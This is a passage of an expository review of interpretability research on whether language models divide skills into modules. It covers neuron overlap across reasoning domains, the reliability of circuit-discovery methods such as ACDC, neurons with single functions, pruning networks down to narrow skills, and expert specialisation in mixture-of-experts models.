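Tasks within a domain also use similar words, so the overlaps might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, about half the figure for neurons.

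Belonging to the same domain also predicted overlap between two tasks after controlling for prompt similarity, whichever of the four similarity measures was used. But the effect was much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning (0.14) than for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similarity of meaning probably explains part of the pattern.

As a further control, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with only 124 million weights. It did well on the language tasks but failed at reasoning, usually because it favoured the same answer for both prompts in a pair. Overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 when they left out the language domain. GPT-2 represents the meanings of words about objects and feelings, so the lower ratio counts against the idea that vocabulary alone produces the three reasoning domains.

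GPT-2 is less useful for working out what does produce them, because it differs from the other models in size as well as ability. Attribution patching also has little to measure when a model responds almost identically to two prompts. A better test would compare stages in the training of one large model, before and after it learned to reason.

The controls for meaning compare prompts but not answers. This could matter because the scores come from the last position before the answer. A neuron in a late layer that helps choose between numbers could score highly on many arithmetic tasks without doing any arithmetic. Similarly, a neuron that favours "sad" over "joyful" could help with several tasks about emotion. Han and colleagues found that sums written in words and in digits used many of the same neurons, which is evidence against the crudest version of this explanation. A stronger test would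 use tasks from different domains that all have "yes" or "no" as the answer.

The choice of tasks may also make the domains look more unified than they are. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Five of the eight language tasks concern agreement, such as matching "these" with "boys".

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. The most important units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, but by only 6% to 8% with those for other grammatical patterns. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 patterns. The language domain Han and colleagues found may therefore be largely a group of agreement neurons. If the tasks had involved less agreement, the units found might have looked more like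 the scattered language circuits Hanna and colleagues found.

### How little two tasks in a domain share

Two tasks in the same domain have an overlap of 12.9%, which means they share roughly 23% of their top neurons. Two tasks in different domains have an overlap of 3.0%, which means they share about 6%. The overlap within a domain is high by comparison but low for a module, because more than three-quarters of one task's top neurons are not among the other's.

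The contrast also depends on how many neurons we count. The last column below gives the overlap we would expect between two randomly chosen sets of neurons.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

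With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Some of this narrowing is inevitable, because larger sets overlap more by chance. But the overlap across domains stays well above chance at every cutoff, so the domains also share neurons. Specialisation is strongest among the few most influential neurons, and the larger group ranked below them is more mixed.

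### What matched prompts leave out

The method can miss neurons that matter, such as neuron C in the invented example, which has a large effect on the answer but scores zero because its output is the same for both sums. A real neuron like this might detect that the problem is an addition, or keep the two numbers available while other neurons add them. If such neurons serve several domains, missing them makes the domains look more separate than they are. But they could also be specific to one domain, and then the method misses part of a module, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

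The method would still detect a mechanism the prompts share if that mechanism's output differed between 101 and 102. It is most likely to miss the machinery that sets up a calculation and works the same way whatever the numbers are.

The main ablation can't fill this gap, because swapping neuron C's output for its output on the other prompt changes nothing. Han and colleagues also ablated the selected neurons in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, by setting them either to their average output or to zero. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain.

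| Domain | Output from the other prompt | Average output | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With average or zero outputs, tasks in other domains lost only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the contrast between domains doesn't depend on swapping in misleading values.

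But the falls within domains are much smaller than before. Removing the top neurons for one physical task lowered scores on the other physical tasks by only about two to four points. These neurons evidently carry information that can mislead the model on related tasks, but the model can mostly do those tasks without them. It may have copies of the information elsewhere, or it may rely mainly on other neurons for those tasks.

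These ablations also don't test neurons like C, because attribution patching selected the neurons to ablate. To find the neurons it missed, an experimenter could rank neurons by the estimated effect of setting each to its average output over ordinary text, and repeat the comparison between domains. Including attention heads and earlier prompt positions would also help, since the scores cover only MLP neurons at the last position.

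### Broad domains and narrow ones

These domains are much broader than the ones Fodor had in mind. Grammar is eccentric in his sense, because its rules are of little use outside language. Formal reasoning is nearly the opposite, and Han and colleagues link it to the brain's multiple demand network, which is involved in many kinds of demanding task. Fodor expected people to play chess using general reasoning rather than a chess faculty, and a set of neurons that serves arithmetic, logic and code looks more like part of that general reasoning.

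The results are also awkward for Fodor's view that reasoning is general, because reasoning about objects and reasoning about numbers depend on partly different neurons. If the separation holds up, domains can separate without being eccentric. Only one of the four domains is clearly eccentric, so the results don't show that eccentric domains usually separate.

Han and colleagues didn't test chess. They could test whether a model uses its formal reasoning neurons for chess by ablating them while it chooses moves. Chess might also depend on neurons outside all four domains, or on a mixture.

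The clustering score also makes the match with the brain look more certain than it is. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a scanner, so they assigned tasks to brain networks partly by judgement. They treat physical reasoning as a separate domain, while Mahowald and colleagues list it among the activities of the multiple demand network. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably reflects real uncertainty about the boundary between physical reasoning and that network.

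### Separation without an energy cost

Brains use a great deal of energy. Neuroscientists have suggested that specialised regions exist partly because activating only a few neurons at a time saves some of it. Han and colleagues argue that pressure to save energy can't be necessary for specialisation, because the domains separate in language models even though nothing in their training penalises the number of active neurons.

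This is a good argument against one explanation. It doesn't establish that modularity comes from training for accurate predictions alone, because developers usually also apply *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weight decay resembles a penalty on connections, and penalties on activity and connections can favour specialised neurons in smaller networks. Han and colleagues don't discuss weight decay.

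Weight decay might matter little. It works much like a penalty on squared weights, and in the arithmetic networks that Shi and colleagues trained, that penalty produced far less specialisation than a penalty on the weights' total size. Training otherwise identical models with and without weight decay and comparing the overlaps would test this.

Han and colleagues' preferred explanation for the separation is interference between computations. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel can require deduction, an understanding of motives and knowledge of how bullets travel, all at once. Separate neurons would stop these computations from disturbing one another and let the model learn about one subject without overwriting what it knows about another. This is plausible, but their experiments don't vary the amount of interference. Interference also doesn't explain why the separation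 should appear in individual neurons, since the recurrent networks with tanh kept tasks partly apart using directions spread over many neurons.

They also compare the similarity between models and brains to convergent evolution, as when bats and birds evolved wings independently. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because language models learn from text that people wrote. If people's brains handle feelings and arithmetic separately, their writing may separate them too, and a model could learn the division from it. Finding the same division in models trained on something other than human writing would be better evidence that intelligent systems in general tend to develop it.

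## Copying and addition circuits that look specific to one task

The 46-task study sorted skills into four broad domains. Circuit researchers usually start instead with one narrow task, such as copying a word or adding two numbers, and look for the parts of a model that perform it. They nearly always find some, so a published circuit for a task is weak evidence that the task has its own mechanism.

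### How a program finds a circuit

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, by switching off components and tracing the effects back from the output. Programs now do most of this work. One of the best known, ACDC, treats the model as a network of connections, one for each case in which a component reads what an earlier component wrote. The language model Pythia-1.4b has 80,581 of them. ACDC works as follows:

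1. Take pairs of prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task needs.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace the signal on one connection with the signal it would carry on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this changes the model's probabilities for the next word.
4. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good.
5. Move on to the next connection, leaving the earlier deletions in place. The connections that survive are the circuit.

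Faster methods estimate an importance score for every part, much as attribution patching does, and keep the top 10% or so.

Both approaches return a circuit for any task the model can do. A ranking always has a top tenth, and if the answer depends on the prompt, cutting some of the connections must change it. Either approach would therefore return a circuit for completing "The day after Monday is", but neither checks whether the same connections matter for anything else.

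Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several ways of explaining networks, including some based on interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title of their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

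### One copying task and 75 circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different connections in the circuits for two tasks show that the model does the tasks in different ways. They kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were.

The task is to copy a word from earlier in a list. In a shortened example, the list contains "lamp river cold garden", some unrelated words, and then "lamp river cold" again, so the correct next word is "garden". The rule is the same for common and rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues made four sets of words, from rarer to more common, with matching word lengths, and a fifth set that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

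The circuits passed the usual checks. In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits left accuracy at or very near zero. Every circuit also did better than 100 same-sized random sets of connections.

The copying circuits also looked specialised, especially in the larger models. About 74% of a circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words in the smallest model, compared with only 27% in the largest. Someone who compared only the lists of connections might conclude that larger models develop separate copying mechanisms for common and rare words.

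The table shows why that would be a mistake. The first column of figures gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits from repeated searches with the same set of words, and the second gives the overlap between circuits from different sets. Bayat Makou and colleagues also started with the connections common to all five sets and added the ones found for only one set. The last two columns give the resulting gains in accuracy, in percentage points, on that set and on the others.

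| Model | Overlap, same set | Overlap, different sets | Gain on that set | Gain on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits for different sets overlapped only slightly less than circuits for the same set, so most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than from how common the words were.

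The gains are better evidence because they show what the connections do. In the largest model, connections that seemed specific to one set of words gave the other sets 97% of the benefit (73.3/75.6). The same number of random connections added only one point.

Connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model with more than 70 million weights. In the largest model, the connections that appeared for all five sets recovered only 14%.

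Redundancy is the likely explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that connections A and B carry the same signal, and that ACDC deletes any connection whose removal changes the output by less than 0.001. With common words, removing A changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC deletes A and then has to keep B, the only connection still carrying the signal. With rare words, removing A changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A and deletes B. The two circuits therefore have no overlap, although the model processes both kinds of word in the same way.

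Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on ACDC. They took the model's internal activity just before its answer to one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same set of words.

Word frequency did affect when the model settled on its answer, which was about 78% to 90% of the way through its layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common words. A shift towards later layers can therefore happen without a separate mechanism. In Maia-3, the chess network, the effects of ablation also moved to later layers as the rating rose, but that shift alone doesn't show that a separate mechanism exists.

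### A task with two real mechanisms

To check whether the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the network had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised.

Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying and spared the memorised table, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. This double dissociation showed, before anyone searched for circuits, that the two rules depended on different parts of the network.

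ACDC and the transfer test detected the separation in those six networks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Parts found only for one rule did not help with the other.

The control is also a small example of general learning producing separate parts, since nobody assigned copying to the attention heads and memorisation to the MLP blocks. But the rules were chosen to need different operations, and copying requires moving information between positions, which only attention heads can do.

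Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on the choice between "is" and "are" and again found different circuits that worked almost equally well across sets of words. They still tested only two tasks in one family of fairly small models. Their circuits consist of connections between whole components, and ACDC keeps or deletes a connection at every position in the text at once, so they could have missed separate mechanisms inside one MLP block or at different positions. The control also doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms competing inside an ordinary language model. They claim only that a difference in structure isn't enough to establish a difference in mechanism, which leaves open that some differences between circuits are real.

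Transfer tests can also mislead, because their results depend on which connections the experimenter leaves active. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search had deleted. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets by 85 points. A circuit can therefore seem almost complete even when it lacks most of what the task needs.

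### Computing a specificity gap

Li and Subramani studied the opposite problem, in which circuits for different tasks look much the same. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, two sets of science questions, one easier and one harder, and working out who receives something in a sentence, such as completing "Ana and Ben went out, and Ana gave the keys to" with "Ben".

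They measured specificity with what they call the *specificity gap*:

specificity gap for task A = fall in accuracy on A when its own circuit is removed − average fall on A when another task's circuit is removed

In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, removing the circuit of neurons for addition eliminated all the model's accuracy on addition. Removing another task's circuit reduced addition accuracy by about 28% on average, so the gap was 72% of the original accuracy. When the circuits consisted of whole components instead of neurons, the average gap for this model was −0.2%, so removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task no more than removing another task's.

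Neuron circuits were far more specific than component circuits in all five models and with both search methods. This was still true when Li and Subramani replaced activity with its average value instead of zero. Larger circuits were less specific, as in the four-domain study. With one method, for example, keeping the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10% lowered the neuron gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

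Averaging over the other tasks can hide a shared mechanism. Suppose that removing one of the five other circuits also destroyed addition completely, while removing any of the remaining four did no harm. The average damage would be 20% and the gap 80%, even though two of the tasks depended on the same neurons. The two sets of science questions come closest to this case. Their neuron circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair in any model exceeded 0.19. Reporting the effect of each circuit on each task is safer.

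### Why component circuits look alike

Component circuits overlap partly because they can include most of a model's MLP blocks. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the addition circuit for a typical example contained 24 components, nearly all MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard overlap of at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

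The other search method selected more attention heads. This helps explain why circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than circuits that one method found for different tasks. Some features of a circuit that seem specific to the task come from the search method instead.

But some components do seem to serve many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in logic problems, and 47% to the names in sentences about giving. It seems to attend to whatever the question is about, but someone who studied only addition could easily have concluded that it was specific to digits.

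Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported this kind of reuse in 2024, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, working out who receives something and naming an object's colour, and found that the two circuits had 78% of their attention heads in common. They took this as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani suggest that almost every task may need those heads. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing tasks that shouldn't share the algorithm, and in Li and Subramani's experiments even addition and science questions had overlapping component circuits.

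Few of the neurons in a neuron circuit recur from one example to the next, though the model may still use the same method for each example. Li and Subramani split the activity of Gemma 2 2B into features, which are directions that a second network had learned to pick out. In the task of naming who receives something, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, which cuts its probability by a factor of more than 160,000.

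Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that pick out the name change with the example. This would make sense if the model uses different features to choose "Ben" than to choose "Maria". A circuit limited to recurring features would then leave out the ones that give the answer, even if the model follows the same procedure each time.

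### Addition outside arithmetic

Li and Subramani compared component circuits for each pair of tasks by separately removing the components the two circuits shared and those found in only one. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when the components exclusive to its circuit were removed, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

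This is the best candidate for a task-specific mechanism in their study, though a 25% loss elsewhere is not negligible. Its specificity was also tested only against five tasks that involve no addition. Components that add numbers can look specific to arithmetic problems if nobody tests other tasks that require addition, just as some transistors seemed to serve only one video game.

Many kinds of text require addition. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes features that help a Claude model add, including one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. This feature is also active in text that contains no arithmetic problem. For example, it helps the model predict a journal article's year from its volume number, because the year is the volume number plus a fixed starting year.

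The features in Claude and the components in Li and Subramani's models are different units in different models, so a finding about one can't be assumed to apply to the other. Still, the Claude result shows how a mechanism can perform one narrow operation, addition, in a wide range of contexts, including bibliographies.

Chess could draw on the same mechanism. Players often count a queen as nine points, a rook as five and a knight as three, and add up each side's pieces. If a language model does this with its ordinary addition neurons, a search for its chess circuit would find those neurons too. Ablating them might harm its chess but not its knowledge of history or grammar, so they could be mistaken for a mechanism specific to chess unless someone also tested the model on other addition tasks, such as totalling a shopping bill.

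### Neurons with one job

In late 2026, several researchers argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak a response must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

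A single job can span several subjects. A neuron in an early image model became famous for responding to both cats and the fronts of cars, which looked like two unrelated jobs. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape found in both. If so, the neuron has one job, which is specific to neither cats nor cars.

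A neuron can also come to respond to more things during training. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. This history explains why one neuron responds to both the letters and the phrase, but spelling and home repairs wouldn't ordinarily count as one domain.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

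One neuron adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing it might harm a model's knowledge of both computer security and the Bible, so an ablation test that compared only those two subjects would suggest that they share a mechanism, which is true only in that both use the same name.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, classify neurons in a way that fits these examples. They group a neuron's activity by its computational role, meaning which earlier parts of the network drive it and how later parts use its output, and treat the subject of the text as secondary. Most neurons they studied had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some mixed several roles.

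Chris Potts of Stanford, quoted in the news report on Cammarata's essay, regards it as little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their predictions almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has one job, a model may combine very many jobs to predict a single word.

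A model can have neurons that each perform one function whether or not it has a chess module. Some neurons might only recognise openings or only track whether a king can castle, and those could form a module. Or the model might play chess using neurons for adding, comparing, copying and recalling names, each of which is also used in many other kinds of text. The share of neurons with one function is the same in both cases.

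## Separating a narrow skill from a general model

A model may be impossible to separate by subject even if each of its neurons has a single function. The practical test is to try separating it. If a language model has parts specific to chess, an engineer could keep only those parts to get a small chess program, or delete them to get a model that has lost only its chess ability. Developers might want the first for a coding assistant, which doesn't need information about recipes, and the second to remove detailed knowledge of dangerous biology, which would make a model safer to release.

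### A skill that builds on simpler ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, first asked whether one could train a network on the narrow skill alone, without a general model. In their test, the network receives a string of bits (0s and 1s) and must compute a parity, which is whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. The first few bits, called control bits, indicate which task to do.

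A small version has two control bits and four task bits. Task A depends on the first two task bits and task B on the last two. When both control bits are on, the network has to do the composite task, which is to output the parity of all four task bits. For example, if the task bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct output is 1.

| Control bits | Task | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | A | 1, 0 | Odd |
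| 0, 1 | B | 1, 1 | Even |
| 1, 1 | Composite | 1, 0, 1, 1 | Odd |

The composite answer follows from the two simple ones, because an odd number plus an even number is odd. The network has to learn this rule, and which bits count, from examples alone.

The main experiment had four simple tasks, each depending on its own four of the 64 task bits, and a composite task that depended on all 16 bits used by the simple tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five tasks, and 27 of them learned the composite within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the composite alone for the same number of examples, and none learned it.

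The difference is so large because a network learning parity gains nothing by finding only some of the 16 relevant bits. Even with 15 of them, it can still only guess. But a network that already computes the four simple parities only has to combine four answers. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned the composite less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly. This fits the explanation, since a second layer can combine what the first has computed.

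So a narrow skill can depend on broader training. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large body of text. AlphaZero also learned chess from chess games alone. The training in this experiment wasn't very broad, since every added task was a component of the composite task, and nothing suggests that unrelated tasks would have helped as much.

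When one skill builds on simpler ones, it should be possible to remove it and keep the simpler ones, but not the reverse. Deleting the part of the network that combines the four parities would leave the simple tasks intact, but deleting the part that computes one simple parity would also ruin the composite task.

### Pruning a network down to one skill

The alternative is to train a general network and then *prune* it, which means deleting neurons for good. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite, and tried to keep one composite and lose the other. The two families depended on different bits, so a network could in principle have handled them with entirely separate neurons. They pruned as follows:

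1. Remove each neuron in turn and measure how much the error on the wanted composite changes.
2. Delete neurons permanently, starting with those that made the least difference.
3. Train what is left on the wanted composite for 1,000 steps, which is too short a time to learn it from nothing.

If the skill returns after so little training, much of its mechanism must have survived the pruning. But Michaud and colleagues could often recover some of the unwanted composite skill too, even after deleting as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted one. Some neurons mattered for most of the tasks in both families.

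Entanglement varied greatly with the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. In some networks, pruning for one composite did eliminate the other. The tasks were equally eccentric in every network, so eccentricity can't explain why pruning separated the skills in some networks but not in others.

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on the wanted composite, with a penalty that favours sparse networks:

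penalty = λ × total over all neurons of √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights)

This penalty pushes weights all the way to zero, like the one that made the arithmetic networks sparse, but it tends to eliminate whole neurons at a time. After 10,000 steps with this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could prune more of the network than before, and they could no longer recover the unwanted composite at any level of pruning.

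This does not show that the network contains two modules, because the extra training used only the wanted composite and did not train the network to preserve the other composite.

 

The method can extract one skill from a general network. Removing one skill while keeping the rest is harder, because the extra training would have to cover every skill being kept.

### Keeping a language model's Python

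Pruning also did well on handwritten digits, where the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones. Pruned networks could reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Networks trained from scratch, or trained to imitate a larger network, couldn't do so consistently.

Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. Pruning quickly made its predictions worse, but further training on Python restored them. This took much less data than training a model of the same size from scratch.

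They also compared targeted pruning with random pruning. In one test they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the numbers in the residual stream, choosing those estimated to matter least for Python. After 5,365 steps of further training, the model had returned to the original's loss of about 1.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the right next token (a word or word fragment) a probability of 27%. A model that had lost the same number of parts at random reached nearly the same loss, 1.301.

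This suggests that Python has no compact set of neurons of its own, or at least none that the method could find. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The importance estimates tracked the true effects of ablation fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80, on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for numbers in the residual stream (0.05), so part of the targeted pruning was close to random. Targeted pruning also had an advantage at first, and thousands of training steps can rebuild what pruning destroyed. Michaud and colleagues tested these models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pruned models had lost anything else.

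Attention heads may be easier to separate. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities depend on a small number of heads, and that ablating those heads selectively removes the capability. Both results could be right, since they concern different parts of a model.

### Models with separate parts by design

Many large language models already consist of parts that an engineer could delete one by one. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces the MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, describe the usual procedure, which each such layer repeats for every token:

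1. A router, which is a grid of weights, turns the token's current list of numbers into one score per expert.
2. A standard formula, softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. The layer keeps the few experts with the largest weights, such as 8 out of 128, and ignores the rest.
4. Each chosen expert processes the token as an ordinary MLP block would.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the residual stream.

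If a layer had four experts with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and used only the two with the highest weights, it would add half the first expert's output and three-tenths of the second's. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

Designers of a mixture-of-experts model don't assign subjects to its experts. The router learns along with the rest of the network, usually with an extra penalty for overusing some experts and neglecting others. The word "expert" therefore describes how designers hope the work will divide.

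### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the hope is mostly disappointed. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains, such as mathematics and the humanities, and tested three models on them. For each layer and domain, they averaged the weight that the router gave each expert. An expert became a candidate if it ranked in the top six or eight (the number of experts the model uses per token) in at least eight of the nine domains. A layer's *standing committee* is the set of candidates that best combine a high average rank with a steady rank across domains.

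| Model | Experts per layer | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

These are large shares for so few experts, but the committee captured a majority of the routing mass in only 15 of the 90 layers. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write in their abstract that the committee consistently captures "the majority of routing mass".

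Their method may also have favoured experts shared across subjects. By default, they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end similarly whatever the subject. When they repeated the analysis with one of the models on ordinary web text in ten languages, they still found committees of one to four experts with 12% to 66% of the routing weight. The question format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although this test compared languages rather than subjects.

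Switching off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy from 39% to 12% for an early layer and to 3% for a late one. The model often failed to give any answer. The study didn't compare this with switching off other experts, so the damage may not be specific to committees. Still, deleting a committee wouldn't work as a way to remove one subject, because the model evidently needs those experts for other subjects too.

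A model can have both a committee and specialist experts. An expert used only for chemistry could never qualify for a committee, so finding a committee provides little evidence about how many such experts there are. Wang, Xu and colleagues themselves think experts outside the committee handle specialised knowledge.

### Experts that matter for one subject

*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a more direct search for specialists. The researchers deleted the experts that ranked in the top 128 for only one subject, then tested the model on competition mathematics, science questions and programming.

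| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Specific to mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Specific to science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Specific to programming | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each deletion lowered the score on its own subject by 7 to 12 points and changed the other scores by at most 2.3, so every pair of subjects shows a double dissociation. This is good evidence that some experts specialise by subject without anyone assigning them to it. However, deleting a subject's experts came nowhere near removing the capability, since the model kept 83% to 88% of its score on that subject.

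How much domains overlap in the experts they use depends on how many of the top-ranked experts are counted. *PreMoE* (2025) reports that different domains in DeepSeek-R1 share 80–86% of their top 128 experts, 28–42% of their top 16 and only 4–16% of their top two. This is nearly the reverse of the committee result, in which all domains shared the highest-ranked experts. The two studies used different models and may have ranked experts differently. Applying both rankings to one model would help show which pattern is usual.

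Models also differ in how many of their experts favour one domain or language. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, found that only a minority of experts in three models favoured one domain. In one model, Mixtral, reducing the routing weights of such experts lowered accuracy at recognising emotions from 51% to 43%. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares Hebrew and English. It classifies 18 of the 128 experts in a Nemotron model as Hebrew, 16 as English and 94 as shared, whereas more than half of the experts in a Qwen model favoured one language.

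### What the experts divide up

Experts may specialise in operations rather than subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the passages in which each contributed most. They conclude that experts typically perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. Removing that expert would presumably make the model worse at handling both physics and economics papers.

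A few of the descriptions are as narrow as chess. One OLMoE expert seems to complete terms from role-playing games, such as "Damage Reduction" for "DR". It probably does other things too, because OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts for each token. The average expert therefore handles one token in eight, and role-playing games can hardly make up an eighth of ordinary text. Each description is based on 20 passages, so it is better evidence of what an expert specializes in than of everything it does.

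*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains why the divisions between experts can be hard to name. The router only multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token by fixed weights, so tokens with similar lists go to similar experts. Experts can therefore divide by subject only to the extent that these lists differ by subject.

The experts a model uses can change within one conversation. While reading, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used almost the same experts in late layers for a difficult exam question as for a passage about Wimbledon. The experts diverged once it began answering the question. An engineer who tested only the reading stage might delete experts that seem idle but that the model needs for writing.

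The boundaries between experts may not match the boundaries between domains. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each neuron inside the experts contributed in six models, and took the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%. The neurons for one domain were spread over many experts that also served other domains, although some experts held more than their share. This would explain why some researchers find that experts are specialists and others find that they are generalists.

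It also suggests deleting neurons instead of experts, but which neurons are found depends on the test's format. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons. Deleting the mathematics neurons found with multiple-choice questions might therefore leave much of a model's ability to write out a solution intact.

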